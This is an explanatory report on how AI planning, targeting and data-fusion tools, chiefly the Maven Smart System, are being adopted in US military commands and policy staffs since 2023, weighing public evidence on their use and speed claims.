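# AI planning and analysis tools in military commands and policy staffs since 2023

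## How military decisions are prepared, and what it means to adopt an AI tool

Military headquarters and foreign-policy staffs prepare decisions that other people make. They collect reports, estimate what an adversary is doing or planning, write plans, and condense the result into a short briefing for a commander, a minister or a president. Since 2023, AI software has entered this work. Some programs mark vehicles in satellite pictures or combine many data feeds on one map, while others summarise documents and draft text on request. These programs are called decision-support tools because they prepare information or options for the person who decides. This report covers which of them headquarters and policy staffs use, and how close that use comes to choices about war.

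Public discussion tends to be vague about both how military decisions are prepared and what it means to adopt an AI tool. A planning officer's software may affect what reaches the President, even if the officer works many levels below him. A statement that "the military has adopted AI" may be based on anything from a press release to a planning cell that cannot finish its morning work without the tool.

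Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the defence department and its central AI office both have new names. The Department of Defense also uses the name Department of War, under an executive order of 5 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, treats this as a secondary designation, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that a formal change would take an act of Congress. On 13 November 2026, the department renamed its central AI office from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which draws on the official release. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial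 intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name marks no technical milestone, and the office's programmes continue under it.

### From the staff to the President

The United States runs its military operations through combatant commands. Each is a headquarters, led by a four-star general or admiral, that directs all US forces in one region or for one function. Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip the forces that the combatant commands use.

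Three directorates of the command's staff do most of the preparation for a decision to use force. The intelligence directorate (J2) estimates what an adversary has and what it will probably do. The operations directorate (J3) runs current operations, including strikes, while the plans directorate (J5) works on what may come next. Lawyers, logisticians and others add estimates. Mid-ranking officers do much of the writing, so they will usually be the first users of a tool that drafts or summarises.

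By law, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander, "unless otherwise directed by the President" (U.S. Code, 2011). The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, may pass orders along this chain but has no command authority. He influences decisions through advice, and the Joint Staff, which works for him, reviews the commands' plans and prepares that advice. Congress holds the constitutional power to declare war.

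Orders go down this line, while options for the President also go up through a set of committees that combine the military view with the diplomatic, economic and legal ones. President Trump set out the current arrangement on the day he took office, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). Policy coordination committees, mostly of assistant secretaries, develop options and analysis. The Deputies Committee, of the departments' second-ranking officials, must ensure that issues "have been properly analyzed and prepared for decision". The Principals Committee, at Cabinet level, develops recommendations for the President and may settle, by full consensus, matters that do not need his attention. The President chairs the National Security Council itself, which sits above these committees, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs attends as a non-voting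 adviser. The Council's staff is responsible for distilling the options for the President and may add some that no department proposed.

The same memorandum, however, lets the National Security Advisor decide who attends and take the need for secrecy into account, and secrecy is especially important when the subject is an attack. A decision for war might therefore pass through several committees and their staffs, or involve only a handful of people.

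By either route, someone at each level shortens what came from the level below. A forty-page intelligence estimate becomes two pages, then one slide, then a sentence that an adviser says aloud. If an officer uses a language model to write the first summary and it omits a caveat, every later version may lack that caveat too. The omission could then affect a decision by a President who has never heard of the tool.

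### One strike, or a war

One kind of military decision is whether to carry out a particular strike, such as sending one aircraft to hit one launcher this afternoon. A commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the authority, makes this decision under rules that superiors approved beforehand, and refers some sensitive targets to those superiors. Software already supports several steps of this process. One example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a US intelligence and targeting platform built by Palantir. A single user can pick a target that an AI model has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

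An escalation decision is a choice by senior leaders to begin, widen or intensify the use of force, or to threaten it. It depends on how the adversary will respond, what allies will tolerate, whether the law permits it and what the country will bear, and targeting databases contain little of this information.

The 2026 war with Iran illustrates the difference between using AI to carry out a war and using it to decide whether to fight. According to CSIS, US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before the system existed. These strikes carried out an earlier decision to go to war, so their number alone is poor evidence that AI had a part in that decision.

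The two affect each other, though. A President whose forces can hit 1,000 targets on the first day has an option he would not have if they could hit only 100. And a strike on the wrong building can widen a war without any leader choosing to do so.

### How a staff makes a plan

The campaign plan falls between the single strike and the President's choice, and US staffs write it by a standard method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, as the keystone manual for planning. The manual is official advice, but the commander's judgment overrides it. In practice, staffs skip and merge steps, especially when they are short of time.

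Suppose the Secretary of Defense asks a command for ways to keep a strait open to merchant ships while a hostile state threatens to close it. The staff starts with *mission analysis*. It works out what the task requires, including unstated tasks such as clearing mines. It lists the known facts, the assumptions it must make where facts are missing, and the limits on what it may do. This produces a restated mission and the commander's guidance on how to carry it out.

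The staff then *develops courses of action*. A course of action is one complete way of carrying out the mission: who does what, where, when and to what end. One might have warships escort convoys. Another might have aircraft destroy the missile batteries on the hostile coast. Each has to be adequate to the mission, feasible with the forces at hand, acceptable in its cost and risk, complete, and really different from the others. (Staffs do sometimes write one serious option and surround it with weak ones.)

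Next the staff *wargames* each course of action. Officers talk or play through it as a series of actions, reactions and counteractions, usually with someone from intelligence playing the adversary. They look for points where the plan could fail, such as escorts running short of interceptors on day four or strikes on the coast provoking missile attacks on an ally's port. Then the staff *compares* the courses of action against criteria such as speed, risk to the force and risk of a wider war, often in a scored table. The last step is *approval*. The commander picks one, changes one, combines two or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes a full plan or order. If the plan would commit the country to fighting, the Secretary or the President must approve it.

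In this example, the staff partly makes the escalation decision before anyone senior sees it. The escort option leaves the hostile coast alone, while the strike option attacks another state's territory. If the staff had never drafted the escort option, the President might have faced a choice between bombing and doing nothing. A tool that helps write the list of options is therefore closer to an escalation decision than one that speeds up a strike, even if it looks like only a writing aid.

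The планning process depends on how much time the staff has. In peacetime, a staff may spend many months on a plan, with reviews by the Secretary's office, and the finished plan is kept in case it is needed. In a crisis, the staff has weeks, days or hours. It adapts the closest existing plan and replaces the full wargame with a conversation, and senior leaders may ask for options before the analysis is done. The time saved by a fast drafting tool would matter most in a crisis, but that is also when officers have the least time to check what the tool produced.

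### What the software does

Before 2023 staffs did nearly all of this by hand, with slides, spreadsheets, email and chat. AI had a narrow role. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, worked on recognising objects in imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, who now heads the Super Intelligence Office, recalled that staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems when preparing a strike. Both men have led work on replacing these methods, and Cukor's figures sound more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. But their complaint is easy to believe, because CSIS also describes analysts consulting printouts from terminals in different places.

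The tools that have come in since then differ in what they do and in how they go wrong.

*Computer vision* finds and labels objects in pictures or video. In MSS, a yellow box marks a possible target on the user's screen, and a human analyst reviews the label. The appeal is that software can go through far more imagery than people can. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's imagery. A vision model can mislabel a bus as a missile launcher or miss a real launcher. An analyst who has the picture and a few minutes can often catch the mislabeled bus, but a missed launcher is harder to catch because there is no label on the screen to check.

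A *data-fusion platform* combines drone and radar feeds, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces in one place, usually on a map. Much of this is ordinary database engineering with some AI, such as an algorithm that ranks the aircraft available for a strike. Typical faults are a position that is two hours out of date or a feed that dropped out without anyone noticing.

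A *large language model* is an AI model trained on very large bodies of text that can summarise, answer questions and draft. The same model can serve both an intelligence officer and a lawyer, which no vision model can do. It can also produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, or leave out important information, and a reader who has not seen the source text has little chance of noticing. Developers can set up a language model as an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out several steps of a task.

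MSS contains all three. A report that US forces "used AI" in an operation could therefore refer to a yellow box around a truck, a map, or a paragraph about an adversary's intentions. Of these, the paragraph matters most for escalation and is the hardest to trace afterwards.

### Which network the tool is on

Whether a staff officer can use a tool depends on classification rules as much as on technology. The Pentagon keeps separate networks for unclassified work, for material up to secret, and for top secret intelligence. Serious war planning happens on the classified networks, and officers are not allowed to enter a secret plan into a chatbot on the unclassified one.

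The department grades cloud environments by Impact Level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines the level in its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* by both how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if somebody stole it, corrupted it or cut off access to it. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data and Level 6 covers secret data. "Impact Level 7" is a looser term that the Pentagon applies to more highly classified environments. DISA removed the guide's section on clouds above secret in the 2016 edition "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

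Security officials must approve software for each of these networks before it may run there. This approval is called accreditation, and accreditation at one level does not carry over to the next. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial language models, is cleared for Level 5, according to a timeline on the CDAO website, so an officer may use it to rewrite a training schedule but not to compare secret courses of action. Moving a model to a classified network takes substantial engineering. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that integrating a model there involved far more than putting software on a public cloud, and that he could not easily replace the department's existing model with a few others. A tool's accreditation level is therefore one of the better public clues to what staff can do with it.

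### Six stages of adoption

Accreditation is one of several steps between announcing a tool and changing how staff work. The table lists six steps, with the kind of evidence that would place a tool at each.

| Stage | What is true of the tool | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | An agency or company has said in public that it exists or is coming | A speech, press release or demonstration |
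| Contracted | An agency has signed an agreement for it | A contract notice |
| Accredited | Security officials have approved it for a given network | An authorisation at a stated Impact Level |
| Accessible | Staff can open it at their own desks | Working accounts on the right network |
| Used | Staff do real work with it, outside trials and training | Usage counts, or accounts from users of what they did |
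| Relied on | Staff could no longer do the work in the same time or manner without it | What happened when it failed or somebody withdrew it |

Tools usually go through these stages in order, but not always. Staff may try an unaccredited commercial chatbot, and a tool can return to an earlier stage if a contract lapses or users lose interest. The most common mistake is to treat evidence of an early stage as proof of a late one. In 2023 Palantir published a video demonstration in which an analyst asks an AI assistant about a battlefield and receives courses of action. CSIS points out that the video showed an illustrative scenario for future capabilities. It is evidence that Palantir had announced such a tool in 2023, but not that a staff was planning with one.

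A command can contract an AI tool for far more people than use it. In an invented example, a command buys a chatbot licence for 10,000 staff, and 300 of them use it in a typical week. A press officer could truthfully write that the command is "providing AI to 10,000 personnel", but the licence shows only that the tool is contracted. The weekly use shows that it is also accessible to at least 300 people, and presumably accredited for the network they work on. The other 9,700 may have working accounts and see no need for the tool, or nobody may have switched their accounts on. If the 300 are doing real work with the chatbot, it has reached the "used" stage for 3 percent of the people the command paid for.

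Frequency of use cannot show whether a command relies on a tool, so reliance needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose 300 people, or 3 percent of a command, use a chatbot each week. If they are scattered across the headquarters and mostly use it to polish emails, the command could cancel the contract with no immediate loss. But suppose 20 of them form the planning cell and now write the overnight summary in one hour instead of six, and the command has since moved two of the people who used to write it to other jobs. Without the chatbot, the summary would not be ready for the commander's morning meeting. That cell relies on the tool even though the command as a whole does not, and weekly usage is 3 percent in both cases.

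## What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a good tool to examine first because it has gone through most of these stages of adoption in public. Public accounts often shorten its name to "Maven", which confuses the software with the Maven programme. The programme develops and buys military AI, especially computer-vision models that recognise objects in imagery. MSS is the platform on which staff see what those models find, along with a great deal of data unrelated to image recognition. A unit can benefit from the platform's map without trusting the models, and the models can feed other software.

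### From drone video to a shared map

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017 after a $120,000 demonstration. US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software in the field by the end of the year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes the demonstration, drawing on Katrina Manson's history of the project. A startup had trained a model on unclassified drone video to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

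The team met his deadline in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson gave one reason in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The model examined each frame of video separately, so an object's label flickered on and off when the model found it in one frame and missed it in the next. After a specialist came to help the operators adjust the software, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Still, more than half of Maven's detections at that time were wrong.

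Google supplied some of the early algorithms. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, also hoped that Google would build the display, which Manson described to Hendrix as "a kind of Google Earth for war". Google's employees protested in 2018 and the company decided not to renew its contract, although its algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan after the contract ended in 2019. Cukor then asked Palantir to build the display. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not just display it. Over about six months it developed a pilot in competition with other companies, and that pilot became MSS.

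In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, began testing MSS for targeting. In 2022 it was using the system to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day, according to Kraus.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided Maven between two agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps, took the computer-vision models. The CDAO paid for MSS licences and managed the functions that work with text. Even officials have since confused the two parts. In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS* (2025) called MSS a "Joint Program of Record", six months before the Pentagon ordered that it become one. This was probably because NGA's part of Maven already had that status, which *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New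 Defense Contract* (2026) notes.

### One target, step by step

The Maven Smart System (MSS) combines data from many sources on one map. If a drone films an enemy rocket launcher, a radar satellite images it, and someone intercepts a radio call nearby, MSS shows all three together. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Many military sensors produce data in their own formats, so much of the work of combining the data is making the feeds compatible.

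Vision models then search the imagery and draw a box around the launcher. Their accuracy depends on conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that soldiers saw one algorithm get worse when the weather changed. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed a fall in accuracy, which is sensible but doesn't help when they miss one.

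Next, an analyst looks at the image and accepts or rejects the label. The check can be quick. One officer described to Manson rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, needed three mouse clicks to turn an object on the map into a "detection" and send it to the next stage.

When staff accept the label, they agree only that the object is a launcher. They still have to decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is compared with other targets. In the corps' exercises, they made these decisions before assigning any target to a firing unit.

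MSS then proposes ways to hit the launcher. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft, missiles or guns, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, the criteria shown in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. The map can also show where civilians are, according to CSIS, but commanders have to judge for themselves whether a smaller warhead justifies a slower strike.

The request goes up the chain of command for approval, and a person orders the strike. For artillery, MSS can then send the target and the firing order straight to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the software the Army and Marines use to control their guns and rockets. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a delay and a source of error. In a recent exercise described by the U.S. Department of War, a rocket-launcher unit received targeting data through MSS while it practised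 deploying from a transport aircraft. After a strike, drones or satellites observe the target again, and analysts record the damage in MSS.

Air strikes are harder to speed up. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that planned strikes follow a 72-hour cycle whose timeline dates from the Vietnam War. Planners must match each target to a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, a refuelling tanker and radio frequencies, and they have coordinated much of the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. Commanders keep only a few aircraft on alert for urgent targets. A staff with MSS might therefore find a launcher within minutes but wait three days for a bomber if the strike goes into the ordinary air plan.

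Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco classify MSS as a decision-support system, which they define by six functions: taking in data, generating insights from it, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing information, and connecting to other systems. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps while it was helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". The two descriptions are compatible, since people operate most weapons systems. The value of a person's approval depends partly on how long they spend reviewing before they approve.

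### Functions beyond targeting

Palantir lists six baseline functions of MSS in unpublished documentation that CSIS reviewed. Two of them, target management and computer-vision detections, make up most of the workflow above. The other four are battlespace management, deliberate planning and execution, machine-assisted disclosure, and generative AI.

*Battlespace management* is the shared live map. It shows users the same positions, limited by their role and security clearance, so an allied officer can use the same map as an American officer but see less on it. This feature helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise.

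*Deliberate planning* matters more for decisions about war because it includes drafting courses of action, but it is also the function with the least public information. Stanley said in his demonstration that MSS takes users from a target to "a course of action", but he meant the choice of aircraft or weapon to hit that target, not a plan for an entire mission. His demonstration is good evidence that the software helps match weapons to targets, but almost none that it writes campaign options.

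*Machine-assisted disclosure* is for sharing intelligence with allies. Before an American officer can give an ally a report, officials must check whether policy allows its release, which is notoriously slow. Palantir describes a portal that tracks the policies, processes requests and sends approved material to partners automatically. It includes a library of disclosure policies supported by a language model. Errors could be serious, since an ally might receive a secret it should not have or miss a warning it needed.

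*Generative AI* comes through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects MSS to a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. Palantir's documentation covers three tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and work with them, for example by asking questions about a stack of reports. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and software tools. Maven Logic lets staff build and test small functions that run on a language model, without writing code. A planner could, in principle, build one that extracts every mention of a closed bridge from each night's reports.

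Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. These tasks are much closer to the President's decision than drawing a box around a launcher is. But Batir was describing what the models can do, and he gave no example of a command that used them to choose a plan.

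Palantir's own demonstrations are even weaker evidence, though they show that the parts connect. Besides the 2023 video of an imagined battlefield, the company published examples in March 2026 in which outside software fed drone detections into MSS and an AI agent recommended next steps.

| Function | Main public evidence | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding, checking and passing on targets | Interviews and exercise observation by Probasco; Stanley's demonstration | Staff use it |
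| Sending orders to artillery | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | The connection exists in the Army's version |
| Disclosure portal | Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed | The product has this feature; use unknown |
| Threads, Agent Studio and Logic | The same documentation | The product has these tools; use of each unknown |
| Interpreting intent, developing courses of action | Batir's account to Manson; Palantir's 2023 video | A former official considers it possible |
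| Agents that recommend next steps from drone data | Palantir's examples of March 2026 | The company can demonstrate it |

According to news reports, US forces used Claude through MSS during the Iran war. These reports place the language-model layer as a whole at the "used" stage, but they don't specify which tools people used or for what.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most widely repeated figure about MSS comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Since 2020 the corps has run exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise finding and firing at targets, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell was widely considered the most efficient in US military history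 and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise in June 2023. The corps supplied data from MSS. But the study gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target, or something else. The date is also uncertain, because CSIS attributes the result to the 2023 and 2024 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2022.

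The people who made the comparison were also close to the system. CSET did the work with the corps and with the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which had worked with Maven's founders on an early platform. The figure may still be right, but nobody independent of the project has published a measurement that others could check.

The two numbers may also cover different groups. The 20 people worked in the cell itself, while the 2,000 were staff from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted", wording that could include people who supported it from elsewhere. A fair count for MSS would include some of its outside supporters too. At least 21 companies helped to build it, their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and NGA staff produced vision models. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war across a whole country, against an enemy who moved, hid and shot back. Satellites,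 networks and ordinary software improved in the two decades between the cells, so AI can account for only part of the difference.

Maven probably saves a lot of labour. Software that spares staff from moving target data by hand would shrink the team even without AI. The published evidence is not precise enough to support a claim of a hundredfold saving. The study also has no figures on whether the smaller team chose worse targets or overlooked civilians more often.

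### Claims about speed

Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in August 2024 that the corps had cut the time for a "digital target pass" from 743 minutes to under one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The 743-minute figure came from the first Scarlet Dragon trial in 2020, when an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open at the corps' home base and passed the result to a Marine missile unit.

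That was a first attempt with new software, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the corps' first MSS test that year did not go especially well. Cogbill's figure therefore shows how much the developers improved MSS between 2020 and 2024. Comparing its speed with the old method's would require knowing how long a trained staff took without MSS. A target pass also covers only the movement of data, not any discussion of whether to fire.

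Sources report two different tenfold gains. CSIS says the number of targets that US forces could strike in a day rose tenfold, but gives no source for the earlier rate. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models had added a further fivefold increase. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson's account, reports that MSS could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

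By Stanley's count, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. If MSS really could process 5,000 a day, it could handle nearly 15 times as many targets as the forces hit, and something else limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the commanders' own choices. Faster processing would then add few strikes, though it could still change which targets commanders pick by giving them a longer list.

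The 5,000 figure also works out to one target every 17 seconds, day and night. The corps' stated goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would leave less than four seconds for each. Many people can work in parallel, and dismissing an obvious non-target takes little time, but a language model does not make the analysts and commanders who approve targets read five times faster. CSIS holds that MSS speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, whereas Manson reports that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Neither gives an error rate, and speed alone does not show how well the system performs.

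### Contracts and the September deadline

MSS began on temporary, experimental funding. In May 2024 the CDAO awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to move the system from prototype to production, with a first order of $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. The contract initially covered the Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation commands. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, though actual spending can be much lower. By March 2026 all the combatant commands were using MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

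On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. A program of record has its own approved line in the defence budget, so it no longer depends on money found from year to year. Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", which would help with the gaps described above if the results became public. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that his memo contained almost two dozen instructions. These included orders for NGA to hand MSS over to a CDAO programme office and for officials to move the contracts to an existing Army agreement. He let the research and engineering office change the timetable if any task threatened to disrupt service to users.

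The budget request for fiscal 2027 included more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS. CSIS gives a figure of $2.3 billion, which also covers the Joint Fires Network, a companion system for managing battles.

Public sources do not establish whether the department met Feinberg's deadline. In the summer it appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury to direct the MSS programme. When DefenseScoop published *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (2026), a Pentagon official was still saying that the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options". Two senior officials praised MSS at a conference eight days before the deadline, but Harper's coverage, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), does not report them saying that the transition was complete. Reporting on MSS in late October did not settle the matter either. The department may have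 finished on time without announcing it, or it may have delayed, as Feinberg had allowed. The answer probably changes little in the short run for the staff who use MSS, since the existing contract runs to 2029.

### Logistics, budgets and the Marine Corps

The Pentagon now wants MSS to do much more than find targets. Stanley told a conference in Washington that the department was finding uses for it in logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He said it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. If those systems are no longer available, staff may find it hard to stop using MSS, which would be an early sign of reliance.

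By Stanley's account, much of the logistics work is still ahead. The Iran war had shown that commanders needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of their munitions. In September 2026 he said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, from the factory to the front, in one set of data.

MSS already contains the targets that artillery units plan to hit, which provides a basis for forecasting how many shells they will need. To plan deliveries, it would also need data on each unit's stocks, the available trucks and drivers, and the state of the roads. Units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners put much of the delivery plan together by hand in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding all of this to MSS, and consider access to the data a bigger obstacle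 than writing the software. In July 2026 their proposed extension did not exist. Budgeting is at an even earlier stage, and the department says it is "working to include" it.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in opening MSS to an entire service. In August 2025 it bought unlimited access on the secret network for a long list of commands, after trials with a limited number of users in its three main field formations. Marines still had to register with NGA, request an account and wait for a review. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that from 1 October 2026 the Corps widened the licence to every network a person is authorised to use and added its reserve command. An anonymous source told her that this meant unclassified, secret and top secret versions.

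This makes MSS accessible to Marines from headquarters down to small units. The Pentagon counts more than 100,000 users across the department. The Corps told each command to appoint someone to lead the introduction of MSS and said an updated implementation plan would follow separately, so many Marines could get accounts before the plan was issued.

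## The plan to link all US command systems, and the experiments behind it

The Pentagon is spreading MSS so widely because of a larger aim, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). Command and control is the authority a commander exercises over assigned forces. "Joint" means across the Army, Navy and other services, "all-domain" means across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and "combined" means with allies. The Pentagon wants commanders to get the data they need and send orders to the right unit without anyone copying information by hand between systems.

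CJADC2 is "not a single system, but a series of interconnected capabilities", according to *CJADC2*, CDAO's public description. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, collects the definitions that officials used in briefings and strategy papers between 2020 and 2024. Officials called CJADC2 a "warfighting function" and "the art and science of decision-making". They also said it was not a program of record, a single platform, or a concept with one defined end state. Progress is hard to judge because nobody has said what a finished CJADC2 would look like.

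The aim has also changed. In 2019 the department promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", a goal that a senior Air Force official told GAO is now largely viewed as unrealistic and unhelpful. In 2023 the department added allies to the plan and the word "combined" to its name. In October 2024 the team coordinating the effort listed 12 functions that the systems should perform. Several concern moving data, such as tracking a target over time or sharing information with allies. But the list also includes the ability to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses", in GAO's summary, which leaves open whether software or an officer would do the selecting. The department wants this ability, but the requirement is not evidence that any command has it. Its inclusion means that CJADC2 officially covers the options a staff gives its commander, as well as the speed of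 strikes.

### The products that serve the aim

The Maven Smart System has become the main interface for CJADC2. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* says the department's AI-enabled decision-making systems for CJADC2 come "through Maven Smart System".

The Joint Fires Network is a separate product that overlaps with MSS but has a narrower purpose. It gives commanders a continuous shared picture of targets across the region and helps them plan and carry out strikes with weapons from different services and allies. The Pentagon's research and engineering office developed the prototype with Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct US forces in a war with China. In April 2025 it was on its way to becoming a program of record.

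Both are supposed to get much of their data from the War Data Platform. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that his office was building the platform from Advana, an older Pentagon data system that would continue to handle finance and audits.

### What happens in an experiment

The department tests new connections in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). The early rounds involved Northern Command, which defends the United States. In March 2021 it spent two days testing three decision aids meant to give senior leaders "proactive options", according to U.S. Northern Command (2021). The command wanted to deter an adversary well before any fighting. *Army Vantage Supports Global Information Dominance Experiment 3* (Christ, 2021) describes how the third round brought in data feeds from every service and combatant command through Vantage,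 the Army's data platform.

After a break of some months, the CDAO took over the series in 2023 and planned four rounds that year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s AI office rebooting global experiments for JADC2* (2023) quotes Craig Martell, then head of the office, as wanting to "understand what’s the right way to get after JADC2". One round ran from Monday to Thursday, and people joined in person and online from the Pentagon, several commands and other duty stations, according to DVIDS's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (2023). The sixth round was much longer, running from 5 June to 26 July, according to CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023).

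Rounds now take place about every three months, and GAO counted twelve by April 2025. The CDAO runs them with the Joint Staff, and it lists all the services, all eleven combatant commands and some allies as participants. Each round focuses on a particular mission or region and a few urgent problems, which the participants try to solve by combining existing data in new ways. They work on operational networks with live data, so they face the same incompatible formats and access restrictions as staff do in their daily work. If a new connection works, the CDAO makes it available to users and recommends it to the rest of the department.

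According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the CDAO has started a spin-off series, GIDE X, to address integration problems that can stop operators from fully using what the main experiments produce.

The experiments cover three areas. One, called joint kill webs, involves finding targets and acting on them across services. Another involves sharing data with allies. The third, command collaboration, is the closest to the decisions a four-star commander makes. It covers data sharing between combatant commands and tools for seeing risk across the world instead of in one region. For example, if Central Command asks for an aircraft carrier that is now in the Pacific, somebody has to work out how its departure would affect the defence of Taiwan.

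### From a fuel depot to a commander's screen

In the best public account of what a round of experiments produced, the CDAO connected two large data systems so that planners could check whether a proposed course of action could be supplied. GAO does not name the systems or the round, but Central Command officials told its auditors how the work had changed.

In a hypothetical case, a depot near a port records its fuel stock in a logistics database. Under the old method, an operations planner draws up an advance that depends on that port, then asks the logistics planners whether they can support it. Somebody combines the two sets of information in documents and slides, and the staff might learn only then that the fuel will run out on the third day. With the two systems connected, the planner sees the shortage while he is still working on the advance. He can change the route or delay the start,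 so the version that reaches the commander's screen already takes the fuel into account.

According to GAO, this improved the commander's understanding of options and risks, and some of the other commands it interviewed had also adopted the connection. That is evidence that the tool reached working staffs outside the experiment, though GAO reports what officials told it and did not measure the effect.

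This connection can affect which options reach senior leaders, even though most people would call little of it AI. A staff drops courses of action that it cannot supply. In the earlier example of the strait, if the database wrongly shows too few interceptor missiles for the escorts, the staff may drop the escort option within minutes. The slower method used the same stock figures, but the staff had to talk to a logistics officer, who might have known that the figures were out of date.

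Central Command also told GAO that tools from a GIDE round had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This claim may be the source of the tenfold increase that CSIS attributes to MSS. GAO gives no starting figure either, and it credits data sharing and processing in general.

Officials of the 18th Airborne Corps told GAO for the same review that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and that they believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 in the future. GZERO Media reports 5,000 targets a day for MSS with language models, the same number the corps had hoped for at least a year earlier. Both numbers may be right, but GAO ties only the 55 to a real operation.

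### The "minimum viable capability" of February 2024

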